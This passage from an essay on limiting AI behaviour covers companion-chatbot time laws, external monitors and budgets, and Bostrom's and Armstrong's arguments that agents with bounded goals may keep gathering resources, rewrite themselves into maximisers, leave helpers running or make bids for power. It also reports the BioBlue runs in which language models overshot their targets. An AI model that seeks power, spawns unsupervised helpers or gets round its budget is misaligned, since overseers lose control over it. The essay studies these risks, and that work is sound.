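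New York's rule took effect on 5 November 2025. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), as recorded by AGORA, requires operators to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. The notice has to appear at the start of an interaction, though this is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The governor's announcement, as carried by Flack Broadcasting, listed this under "Interrupt extended use". But the notice doesn't have to mention time or suggest a break, so it is a fairly weak interruption. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation.

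California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), also uses a three-hour interval, but only for users the operator knows to be minors. The notice must remind them to take a break and tell them that the chatbot isn't human. The law is enforced through private lawsuits, in which anyone injured by an operator's violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

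China's measures on human-like interaction services have been in force since 15 July 2026. In the full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 18 requires a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI when users show signs of dependence. A separate sentence requires a reminder about time for every two hours of continuous use, without limiting it to dependent users. Just Security also reports that the two-hour reminder applies regardless of age. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says providers owe this reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but the translation doesn't support that reading.

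Under Article 30, where no other law sets a penalty, the Chinese authorities normally begin with a warning and an order to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine can reach 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. These fines are trivial for a large company, so losing the service would be the more serious penalty.

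These rules require reminders, which a user can dismiss and carry on. California has since gone further for children. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, "Adam's Law", which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces the earlier law's duties towards minors. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent or guardian can change these limits, through an account linked to the child's. Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

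The table shows what each rule would do for someone who wanted to talk to a chatbot for seven hours without a break.

| Rule | Users covered | Effect over seven hours |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Everyone | Notices at the start and after 3 and 6 hours |
| California, 2025 | Known minors | Notices after 3 and 6 hours |
| China, 2026 | Everyone | Reminders after 2, 4 and 6 hours |
| California, 2026 | Children, by default | The session ends after 1 hour |

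A rule about continuous use depends on what counts as a break. Neither New York's law nor California's first law defines a "continuing" interaction. If an operator restarted the timer after every five-minute pause, someone could talk to a chatbot all day in stretches of two hours and fifty minutes without ever seeing a three-hour notice. California's daily cap closes this gap, although a child with accounts on three services could presumably spend two hours on each.

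Under Adam's Law, the chatbot's long-term memory is also off by default for children, with some allowance for those aged 16 and over. Without it, the chatbot can't detect that a child has come back with the same worry for the tenth evening running. The operator's timer doesn't need this memory, so it still works, but it measures only time and can't distinguish ten evenings of worry from ten evenings of jokes.

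New York, California and China all exclude work tools from these laws unless the tools also serve as companions, so none of the laws would stop an office assistant from sending someone forty reminders about a dentist appointment.

### Crude but easy to check

The main attraction of a fixed limit is that an outsider can check it. An inspector with a log and a clock can tell whether a notice appeared after three hours, without understanding the model or proving that it meant any harm. A second New York law, signed on 28 October 2026, shows how much harder enforcement is without a number. From January it will ban a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to children, including flattery. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* notes that the law doesn't define flattery. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior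 with kids*, the policy analyst Justine Gluck asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". An operator could reasonably be unsure whether it was complying with this ban, but hardly with a two-hour timer.

Fixed limits also don't depend on the AI having good values. A learned limit may fail if the training went wrong or if the AI has lost track of what it has done. A counter in a separate program still works in both cases, as long as the AI can't change or bypass it.

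Critics usually complain that such limits are crude. A two-hour reminder treats a bored teenager and a grieving widower the same way, and a cap of fifty steps may stop an agent one step before it fixes a hospital's booking system. The industry group Tech:NYC raised a related objection to New York's October law, arguing that children's safety "should not mean cutting them off from tools that help them learn" (Khaleej Times, *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots*, 2026).

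Designers can soften a limit without removing it. They can let a parent change the setting, as California does, or let a user renew an agent's budget. They can also write in exceptions, but somebody or something must judge when each one applies. If an agent may send a sixth message when there is a fire, and the agent decides whether there is one, then a strong incentive to send the message is also an incentive to conclude that there is a fire. It's safer to tie the exception to the building's fire alarm, which the agent doesn't control.

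A harder objection is that an external limit doesn't solve the value-loading problem, because somebody still has to decide how much is enough. Legislators have chosen reminder intervals of three hours, two hours and one hour, and none of the three texts gives a reason for its choice. Only evidence about users can show whether any of these intervals is close to the point where heavy use starts to do harm. Still, people can see, debate and change a number in a statute much more easily than a preference encoded in a neural network.

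An external limit also doesn't have to equal the ideal amount. The office worker was best off with five clips, but with eleven was still no worse off than with none. A designer could tell the agent to aim for five and set the monitor to block the eleventh. On an unusually busy day, the agent could make seven or eight without asking anyone. If its judgement failed completely, the monitor would stop it at ten, and the only harm would be a cluttered drawer.

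## Whether a limited goal gives limited behaviour

The monitor that blocks the eleventh clip doesn't limit anything else the agent does. Once the clips are in the drawer, the agent could go on using electricity, computers and other people's time to make sure it has them. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a capable agent might do this indefinitely, even if its only goal was a fixed number of clips. If he is right, limiting one act may only lead the agent to do another to excess.

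### Counting and recounting

Bostrom argues that asking a paperclip maximiser for exactly a million clips would not limit its behaviour. He reasons that a reasonable agent never puts the probability of failure at exactly zero, since its camera might be faulty or its memory wrong, so it always expects more utility from "counting and recounting the paperclips" than from stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, another post from the reading group on the book, gives the same argument for ten clips.

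An agent that needs *at least* a certain number of items can make spares in case some are faulty. The philosopher John Danaher quotes Bostrom's argument for this in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Suppose an agent needs at least five usable paperclips and one in a hundred is faulty. Making five gives it a 95.1% chance of success, six gives 99.85% and seven gives 99.997%. An eighth adds less than 0.004 of a percentage point, but if making more has no downside, the agent still has enough reason to make it. An agent that needs exactly five would inspect its clips instead, and Bostrom imagines it building a huge computer to rule out some obscure way it might have failed.

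Designers could tell the agent to stop once it is 95% sure it has met its goal. Making five clips would then be enough, but so would building a factory that made success almost certain. According to Danaher, Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees the agent will reach 95% in a way a person would think of. Danaher was unsure what to make of this, because it is hard to know how far-fetched a possibility has to be before we can ignore it.

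A deadline works better. If the goal is to have five clips in the drawer at noon, nothing the agent does after noon can change whether it succeeded, so further counting is pointless. *Superintelligence 12* also suggests short time horizons, because they give the agent less reason to invest in infrastructure. But the agent would still have a reason to use everything within reach before noon, and a deadline a year away would give it plenty of time. Many jobs also have no natural deadline. An office, for example, wants clips in the drawer every day.

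### The price of a check

Suppose that success has a utility of 1 and the agent is 99% sure it has succeeded. Each check finds nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes, and the agent corrects the ones it finds. Four checks raise its certainty from 99% to 99.9999%, which adds 0.009999 to its expected utility. If checks have no downside, the agent does better by making all four and then a fifth.

If each check carries a penalty, the agent should stop when the next check would gain less than the penalty. The first check gains 0.009, the second 0.0009, the third 0.00009 and so on. With a penalty of 0.00001 per check, the agent makes three checks. Even with a penalty ten thousand times smaller, it makes only seven.

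Real checks may be less effective, because an agent that counts again with the same faulty camera will mostly repeat its mistakes. Suppose instead that the doubt falls to a half of its original level after one check, a third after two, and 1/(*n* + 1) after *n*. The *n*th check then gains 0.01/(*n*(*n* + 1)), and the agent makes many more of them:

| Cost of one check | Checks made, if each removes nine-tenths of the doubt | Checks made, if they share a weakness |
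|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.00001 | 3 | 31 |
| 0.000000001 | 7 | 3,161 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

If each check reduces the agent's utility, the agent never gives up more than 0.01 in total on checks, because it can gain only 0.01 from them. A limited goal therefore limits how much the agent uses, provided that everything it uses reduces its utility on the same scale as success. An agent that valued every additional clip would have no such limit.

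Electricity costs the office money, but an agent that cares only about its five clips has no other use for the money. It loses nothing by checking again unless designers penalise the checks or give it other goals that need the same resources. Bostrom allows for this by making exceptions for agents with a special kind of motivation and for goals that penalise plans with very wide effects, which would include the impact penalties described earlier. His argument is sound for an agent with only one goal, but it is much weaker for an agent whose goals compete for the same resources.

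### From satisficer to maximiser

Simon's satisficer might seem to avoid the problem, since it accepts anything good enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that it doesn't. He defines a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a target. For any utility function U,

E[U | a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists],

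because the maximiser always makes the best decision and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong sets aside cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser.) So if a satisficer has a plan that meets its target, it can also meet the target by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to that. For an agent that can easily rewrite itself, this may be less work than a complicated plan.

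A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally needs an expected total of nine clips. On a game show, she gets eight clips if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which would raise her expected total to nine, so she rewrites herself as one. Other commenters pointed out that she could get the same result by choosing her whole strategy in advance. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer that did this would often behave like a maximiser already.

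Some commenters objected to the definition instead. An agent with a target of nine expected clips would accept a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ clips, because the expected number is ten, even though it would almost certainly get none. They preferred an agent that gives no value to clips beyond the ninth, since it would reject the gamble and make nine. But as Armstrong notes in his post, that agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, so it still has Bostrom's problem: it can always become a little more certain that it has nine.

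Armstrong's argument proves less than his title suggests, because it shows that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser, but not that it has a reason to become one. What the agent does depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which the definition doesn't specify. The LessWrong index page *Satisficer* lists a 2015 post by Armstrong titled *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan it finds will probably make five clips by bending wire, since that is easier to think of than rewriting its own code. The danger is greater with a hard target, such as curing a disease, because the agent might think of building a stronger optimiser before it finds a plan it could carry out itself.

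A theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) suggests that lowering the target doesn't help much by itself. In the paper's simplest example, the video-game character Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. A maximiser stays alive in four of the six. Averaged over the six orders, an agent that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 5 has the same two-in-three chance of staying alive, and so does an agent that chooses at random among all three. Survival is more likely because two of the three outcomes require it. By the same reasoning, agents tend to choose positions of power because those lead to more outcomes. But the theorem counts possible goals, and designers don't choose goals at random.

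### How the approaches cope

A dose-response curve for making paperclips doesn't limit counting them, which is a different behaviour and needs its own curve. Recounting clips in an empty office affects nobody's feelings, so a curve fitted to feelings might show no harm at any rate. The rounded peak of the clip curve helps a little by reducing what the agent gains from making sure of its count, though it still gains something. In the office worker's table, the total benefit is 14 after four clips and 15 after five, so a 1% chance of being one clip short lowers the expected benefit by 0.01. If five clips were worth 15 and any other number were worth nothing, the same chance would lower it by 0.15.

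A goal that penalizes the squared distance from a set point has the same rounded shape and the same weakness. A set point for resource use is better because it limits making and checking together. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed a similar cap on the energy an agent may use or the matter it may move. This works only if the designers list every resource. An agent with targets for electricity, wire and money but none for people's time could ask the clerks to recount the drawer all day. It would also be slightly unsure whether it had kept to its targets, and it could use any unlisted resource to check.

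The target ranges proposed by Dima and colleagues remove the motive for checking. If the agent's expected total is already between four and six clips, it gains nothing by becoming more certain of the total. It might still choose a plan that happened to include endless checks, so the designers have to rely on the safety criteria it uses to choose among acceptable plans. A range with an upper limit also stops the agent from handing the job to a machine that maximises the number of clips. It could still hand the job to a machine that maximises the chance of landing in the range, and that machine would have a reason to keep checking, which is the problem Bostrom described.

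Clerks don't build computers to count paperclips, so a quantiliser that samples from their behaviour won't either. But suppose one clerk in fifty spends a whole afternoon recounting, and the agent scores higher the more certain it is of the count. With *q* at 0.1, the agent could spend the afternoon recounting one time in five. Sampling from programmers' work would carry a different risk. Programmers often start an optimising program and leave it running overnight, so an agent that imitates them might build a small maximiser as part of its ordinary behaviour.

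An agent that learned its values from people would also have seen them stop counting, usually after the second try, because they had other things to do. It could learn from this to weigh another check against the time it takes, without anyone specifying that tradeoff. But the tradeoff it learned would reflect the value of human time. A machine that can count the drawer's contents a thousand times a second might reasonably conclude that its own checks use almost nothing of value. It would have to learn separately how much the electricity and computers it uses are worth to other people.

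An outside budget works against both endless checking and self-rewriting, but it doesn't stop what the agent has already started. In fifty steps, an agent could place a standing order for wire and schedule an hourly recount, and both would continue after its last step. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought this was the real problem with satisficers, because a satisficer may build a helper that gathers resources, reach its target, and leave the helper running unsupervised. A shared budget covers only the helpers that the controlling program knows about. Designers would also need a rule that anything an agent starts must end when its budget runs out, and some things, such as an order already on a lorry, are hard to stop.

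### Agents that don't maximise

Sceptics reply that these arguments assume an agent that maximises expected utility, and that current systems don't work that way. An agent built on a language model usually stops when the model outputs a message that the job is done. It doesn't first have to calculate that another check would be worth less than stopping.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes what would help an agent achieve its goals from what the agent will pursue. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals might likewise want to be surer of its clips without being willing to waste the office's electricity on it. Thorstad adds that it may not be obvious that artificial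 agents are well modelled as maximisers of expected utility.

He also asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This supports his claim that language models don't take instructions as literally as Bostrom's machines do. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do several hours into a task, when deciding whether to run one more check that looks harmless.

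One answer to the sceptics is that the problem can arise even if an agent isn't a maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires only that designers can redirect the agent's decisions by changing a setting, such as its reward. They speculate that more powerful training methods will make agents easier to redirect. But they caution that a trained agent may not pursue its reward as a goal, so the theorem doesn't show what goals any particular system has.

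Training gives a simpler reason for concern. If developers reward an agent for a correct final result and don't penalise the steps it takes, training will favour extra checks whenever they make success more likely, whether or not the agent ever calculates an expected utility. This is probably the better answer to the sceptics, because it relies only on how developers assign rewards. It also suggests that developers can address the problem by penalising steps.

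In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents maximise expected utility, although he doubts the arguments that capable agents must do so. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which of two situations an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. An "easy to please" agent, for example, finds most outcomes nearly as good as the best, so it mainly wants protection against a few bad ones. But he argues that most maximisers would have reason to seek near-absolute power unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power had very serious drawbacks for them.

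An agent with a limited goal is often already likely to achieve it. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of getting its five clips. It could try to take control of everything around it, which would guarantee the clips if it succeeded and lose them if it failed. The attempt is worthwhile only if it is more than 99% likely to succeed. An agent that wanted as many clips as possible might accept far worse odds. A limited goal therefore protects against risky bids for power, but less against steps that almost never fail, such as renting another computer. The protection also shrinks as the agent becomes more capable, because more of its plans become nearly certain to work.

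### Evidence that would settle the question

A mathematical proof could settle part of the dispute. It would have to show that, on a finite task, some useful agent design uses only a limited amount of resources, including those its helpers use. It would also have to hold when the agent's observations are unreliable and the agent can rewrite itself. A proof that covered only listed resources would leave the main weakness of resource set points in place. Tarsney would like a related calculation of how likely an agent is to seek power when it is unlikely to succeed and failure would have serious consequences. He says this requires well-founded assumptions about the goals agents will have, which mathematics alone cannot provide.

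An experiment would be easier. Researchers could ask agents to put five clips in a simulated drawer, give them an unreliable counter, and vary the price of each check. They would record how many checks each agent made, what else it used, and which processes were still running after it reported finishing. If Bostrom's argument applies, the number of checks should keep rising as the price approaches zero, as in the table above. If the number levels off even though more checks would clearly improve the chance of success, the sceptics are right about those agents. Pihlakas and his colleagues saw drift in language models, but their result doesn't show how the price of checking affects behaviour.

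Researchers could also test Armstrong's argument by giving the agents access to a stronger optimiser that could finish the task. They would then make the task harder in stages and see whether agents with a modest target began handing it to the optimiser. Repeating both tests on successive generations of models would matter more than any single result, because Bostrom's claim is about agents more capable than those available to test.

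## Whether safe limits can be measured in people

Experiments on agents can show whether the agents ever stop, but the point at which they should stop depends on the people they affect. Henry and colleagues expect to find that point by measurement, as pharmacologists find a safe dose. The legislators who settled on a reminder every two or three hours chose that interval without measuring. The most relevant human evidence so far comes from chatbots and screens, because many people use them every day.

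### Hours that people chose for themselves

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects from these assignments, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

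Only the random assignments can show what the chatbot caused. Heavy use could go with loneliness even if the chatbot affected no one, since people whose friends have moved away are lonelier and have more free evenings. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* gives a similar warning about personal traits. People who saw the AI as a friend were more likely to report bad effects, but the design can't establish that seeing it that way caused them.

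A safe limit would apply to hours of use, which participants chose for themselves. If the heavy users were already lonely, capping their use at an hour a day might leave them just as lonely.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also assigned people to conditions at random, but had only 183 participants. Splitting them across five doses would leave fewer than 40 people per dose, too few to trace a dose-response curve unless the effects are large.

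### Turning up the warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a dose-response experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to a language model's internal activity, to control how much the model tried to form a relationship with the user. A multiplier, λ, set the vector's strength. At +1 the model was warm, talked about itself and claimed to have had experiences, and at −1 it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths, and each person talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

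The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0). Differences are in points out of 100 except in the last row.

| Measure | Warm compared with cold | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose, and faster with warmer models |
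| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell, and faster with warmer models |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 | The benefit of warm models faded |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared after the month, allowing for starting levels |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Compared after the month, allowing for starting levels |

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at 1. This looks like the curve that Henry and colleagues have in mind, but the dose here was the warmth of each conversation. Everyone had the same schedule of conversations, so the curve can't show how many are too many. Kirk and colleagues also ran a second study, in which 1,506 people had a single conversation. The odds of a participant choosing to say goodbye to the model at the end were about twice as high after a month as after one conversation.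 But the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random, so they don't treat the difference as causal.

The results also don't settle which strength is best. Designers who accept every number in the paper could still disagree, because 0.5 is the best of the five settings for people's enjoyment of the conversations and the worst for attachment. The choice already matters, because Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their model at about 0.28.

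Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, so those measures provide no peak and no limit. The topic of conversation did have a small effect on emotional health, which at the end of the month was 0.06 standard deviations lower in people assigned to talk about personal matters than in people assigned to discuss politics. But compared with the single-conversation group, the personal group was no worse off and the politics group was slightly better off. (The paper gives this gain as 0.09 with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, so one of those figures is probably a misprint.) Whether talking to a chatbot about personal matters counts as harmful therefore depends on what people would otherwise have done with the time.

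Two of the findings raise problems for the hormetic model. At its default settings, only about 0.3% of an unpleasant after-effect's concentration remains a day later, so one short conversation per weekday should never lose its appeal. Yet the warm models became less appealing over the whole month. The hormetic model would need a much slower process to reproduce this decline, which may just be novelty wearing off. The other problem is that Henry and colleagues use people's feelings to estimate how useful a behaviour is. In this trial, people found warm models more engaging but no more helpful, and the gap in engagement shrank while judgements of helpfulness hardly changed. A limit fitted to enjoyment would therefore not have reflected how helpful people found the models.

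### The Goldilocks amount of screen time

For *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis*, Przybylski and Weinstein (2017) asked 120,115 English 15-year-olds how much leisure time they spent on screens and surveyed their mental well-being. Well-being was generally highest among moderate users, which fits the idea that a little technology helps teenagers keep up with their friends while too much crowds out other activities. On weekdays the turning point was 1 hour 40 minutes for video games, 1 hour 57 minutes for smartphones, 3 hours 41 minutes for films and television, and 4 hours 17 minutes for computers.

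These figures are closer to best amounts than to safe limits, because they mark the peak of each curve. A teenager who plays games for two hours on a weekday is past the peak but may still be better off than one who never plays. The peak also depends on the day. For games, it was 3 hours 35 minutes at weekends, more than double the weekday figure, perhaps because there is less homework to displace. An app that applied the weekday figure on a Saturday would stop the game almost two hours before the weekend peak.

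The estimates also depend on statistical choices. Before the researchers adjusted for gender, ethnicity and local deprivation, their fitted curve for weekday smartphone use showed well-being falling as use rose, with no peak at any possible number of hours. The turning point of 1 hour 57 minutes appeared only after those adjustments.

The study was a survey, so it can't easily establish cause, as with the voluntary hours in the chatbot trial. Teenagers may spend more time on screens because they are already unhappy. Participants also estimated their own use, and about a fifth reported more than 12 hours of weekday screen time in total, which presumably includes using several devices at once. The link was also weak. Use beyond the turning points accounted for at most 1% of the variation in well-being, and the association was about a third as large as the one with eating breakfast regularly.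 An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre when the study appeared made a similar comparison with a decent night's sleep. A few people could still be seriously harmed even if the average effect is weak, but a weak effect makes the exact limit hard to find.

### How fast feelings fade

To find a limit on how often an act can be repeated, researchers need to know how long its effects last. For a long time they had little data on this. The 2013 paper *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis*, which models drug dependence, left the units of most of its variables unspecified because nobody had the corresponding human measurements.

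The usual method now is ecological momentary assessment, in which people answer phone prompts several times a day about how they feel. In one such study, by Heller and colleagues, positive feelings after winning money faded roughly exponentially, losing about the same fraction of their strength each hour.

Henry's group used the method in Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation*. For four weeks, participants received prompts at 9 am, noon, 3 pm, 6 pm and 9 pm, and they also filled in a survey straight after any sexual activity. The researchers then fitted the curve

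w(*t*) = *a*e^(−*bt*) + *c*,

where *t* is the time since the episode, *c* is the person's usual level of a feeling, *a* is the size of the jump and *b* is how quickly it fades. They compared this with a flat line, which would mean that the episode had no effect.

The changes typically lasted several hours. But Henry and colleagues report the opponent-process pattern in mood, a high followed by a low, only in participants who thought their own behaviour was morally wrong. These participants also felt more shame and guilt afterwards. This is a serious problem for deriving values from moods, because the low seems to depend on values the person already holds. A limit fitted to it would be stricter for people who disapprove of pornography than for people who don't, and it couldn't show which of them was right.

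The study was exploratory and collected too little data to set a limit for anyone. Of the 22 participants, 17 came from an online forum opposed to pornography. The group completed 1,266 surveys, or about 58 each, although the scheduled prompts alone came to 140 per person. Prompts were three hours apart by day and twelve hours apart overnight, so the method would also be poorly suited to tracking a pleasure that halves every 35 minutes, as it does in the hormetic model.

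### The average user

Even perfect data on a group would not give each member's limit. Suppose an app sends encouraging messages, and a person with a safe limit of L gets a total benefit of *n*(L − *n*) from *n* messages a week. Three users have limits of 4, 8 and 12.

| User | Best number | Safe limit | Benefit from 4 messages | Benefit from 8 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0 | −32 |
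| B | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

A study that reported only averages would put the safe limit at 8, which is far too high for A and stricter than C needs. A common limit of 4 would protect A and only slightly reduce C's benefit, from a possible 36 to 32. But if the app had a million users, the first message would harm some of them. Protecting everyone would mean sending no messages, so somebody has to decide how many people the limit may fail to protect.

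The chatbot trial shows how much people vary. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the model rose or fell, and whether their sadness when conversations ended rose or fell.

| Liking | Sadness at parting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Rising | Not rising | 13.8% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.0% |

The researchers regard the last group as showing signs of dependency. They estimate that one extra person joins it for every 23 who use a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also personal instead of political. The first figure implies a rise from about 21% to 25%, so many people showed the pattern even with a cold model. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. "Dependency" is probably too strong a word for some of these people,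 but a single limit would clearly suit the group badly.

### What a mood rating misses

All these studies rely on users' reports of their own feelings. If an assistant applies for jobs on someone's behalf, the applicant may feel more hopeful with every application sent, while employers are overwhelmed by hundreds of them. A limit based on the applicant's mood would be very high. Researchers could survey the employers too, but they would then have to decide how to weigh an employer's irritation against an applicant's hope. Henry and colleagues recognise that people judge their own habits partly by the effects on those around them. They suggest that religions and other social structures may have evolved partly to pass on knowledge of such limits.

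Moods also adjust to circumstances. Participants in the chatbot trial rated the cold models about 0.2 points higher with each session. Perhaps they came to like a businesslike assistant, or perhaps they stopped expecting anything better. The ratings would be the same in either case. The second possibility matters for limits, because someone who has received thirty notifications a day for a year may no longer report being annoyed, even though they have lost the habit of reading for an hour undisturbed. A limit based on their mood would rise as they got used to the interruptions.

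Some philosophers would object to the measure even if it never drifted. They think a pleasant feeling is only one part of a good life, and that people also want their friendships and achievements to be real. Yudkowsky's mind that feels it has helped a friend without ever doing so would give excellent mood ratings. Hedonists would reply that anything else people value must eventually affect how they feel. Even if they are right, a rating taken immediately after a conversation is a poor guide to how someone will feel over time. Warm models improved mood immediately after conversations but had no detectable benefit for emotional health over the month.

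Henry and colleagues list the ethics of using pleasure as a stand-in for human values among their method's open problems. They hope to add social, economic, legal and ethical considerations to the model. That would make it a better guide, but the additions would need weights, which mood surveys can't supply.

### Stricter limits, personal settings and safety margins

One reply from Henry and colleagues is to obey the lowest of the limits for separate emotions, so that enjoying the messages can't outweigh becoming dependent on them. This rule still leaves out other people's feelings, and the designers have to choose which emotions to track. Measurement error also pushes the lowest estimate down. Suppose the true limit is 8 for each of five emotions, and each estimate is equally likely to be 6, 8 or 10. The chance that at least one is 6 is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%, so the app would usually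 be too strict. That is tolerable for encouraging messages but worse for reminders to take heart medication.

Personal settings deal with individual differences more directly. Users could set their own limits, or an AI could adjust each person's limits using their patterns of use and repeated mood surveys. Patterns of use are a risky guide, since almost a quarter of the participants in the chatbot trial became sadder about parting from the model while liking it less. Users' own choices may also drift, because a month with a warm model increased people's wish for AI companionship. It would be safer to ask people for a limit before they start and make them wait a day before raising it. The surveys would also need a limit, as few people want an app to question them five times a day.

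The other reply is to add a safety margin. Henry and colleagues would reduce the limit at first and raise it as trust in the model grows. Toxicologists often divide a safe dose by ten to allow for differences between people. Doing the same here would cut the average limit from 8 messages a week to 0.8. So the size of the margin has to depend on what people lose by going without the behaviour.

Raising the limit requires evidence, and a lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it looks. If none of 100 users comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 users with no cases of harm. These users must be tested at the higher limit, because results from people who get three messages a week don't establish whether eight would be safe. Each step also has to last long enough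 for slow effects to appear. In the chatbot trial, four weeks of conversations had a detectable effect on the wish for AI companionship, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. An app that started at two messages a week and added one every four weeks would take 24 weeks to reach eight.

### A trial that could set a limit

To find a limit for the encouraging messages, researchers would have to set the number themselves. They could randomly assign people to receive 0, 1, 3, 7, 14 or 28 a week for three months, keeping the wording and warmth the same. They would measure mood, sleep, time spent with other people and whether the messages helped, and ask someone else in the household the same questions. They would check again a month after the messages stopped to see which effects had faded.

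The trial would need about 1,570 people in each of its six groups, or roughly 9,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups. Adjusting for people's starting scores would reduce that number. To find personal limits, researchers could test several rates on each participant in random order, with breaks between them, although any lasting attachment would carry over from one rate to the next.

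Before the trial began, the researchers would also have to define what counts as too much. They might set the limit at the point where the average user is no better off than with no messages, or where 1% of users are clearly worse off. The same data could give a limit of 14 under the first rule and 3 under the second. If a behaviour might do serious damage, they couldn't ethically assign the highest rates, so they would have to extrapolate the limit or choose one well below the rates that might be dangerous.

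The result would also go out of date. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. If next year's version of the app writes warmer messages, each message is a different dose, and the old limit may no longer be safe.

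## Whether present agents stop, and what must be counted

Even an up-to-date limit is useful only if the agent keeps to it. Language models can explain why forty reminders are too many, but that doesn't show how they behave after many steps of a task. The most direct test of this behaviour is small and uses models that are now old.

### A hundred rounds of potatoes

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four simple tasks in which more is not always better. At each step, the model received a few numbers describing its situation, replied with how much it would consume or harvest, and then saw its rewards. Each model did every task ten times, with 100 steps each time.

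| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep one level near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both often pushed one level far past its target |
| Divide ten units a step between two goals with diminishing returns | Both often ended up giving everything to one goal |
| Harvest food that regrows faster when more of it is left | One model took too little, and the other took enough to slow the regrowth |

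The failures often began after the model had been doing well, and it usually didn't recover. In one run with two targets, GPT-4o mini managed both levels well until about step 42, then began taking too much of the second resource and finished 227 units over. In another, it had cut its consumption and reduced an excess from 48 units to 31 in four steps. It then started taking five units at almost every step and finished 131 over.

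The most extreme run was 287 units over one target at step 28. The model should have taken nothing more until the level fell. Instead it took 15 units at step 31, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount by five with few interruptions. By step 99 it was taking 325 units in a single step, and the level was 10,984 above its target.

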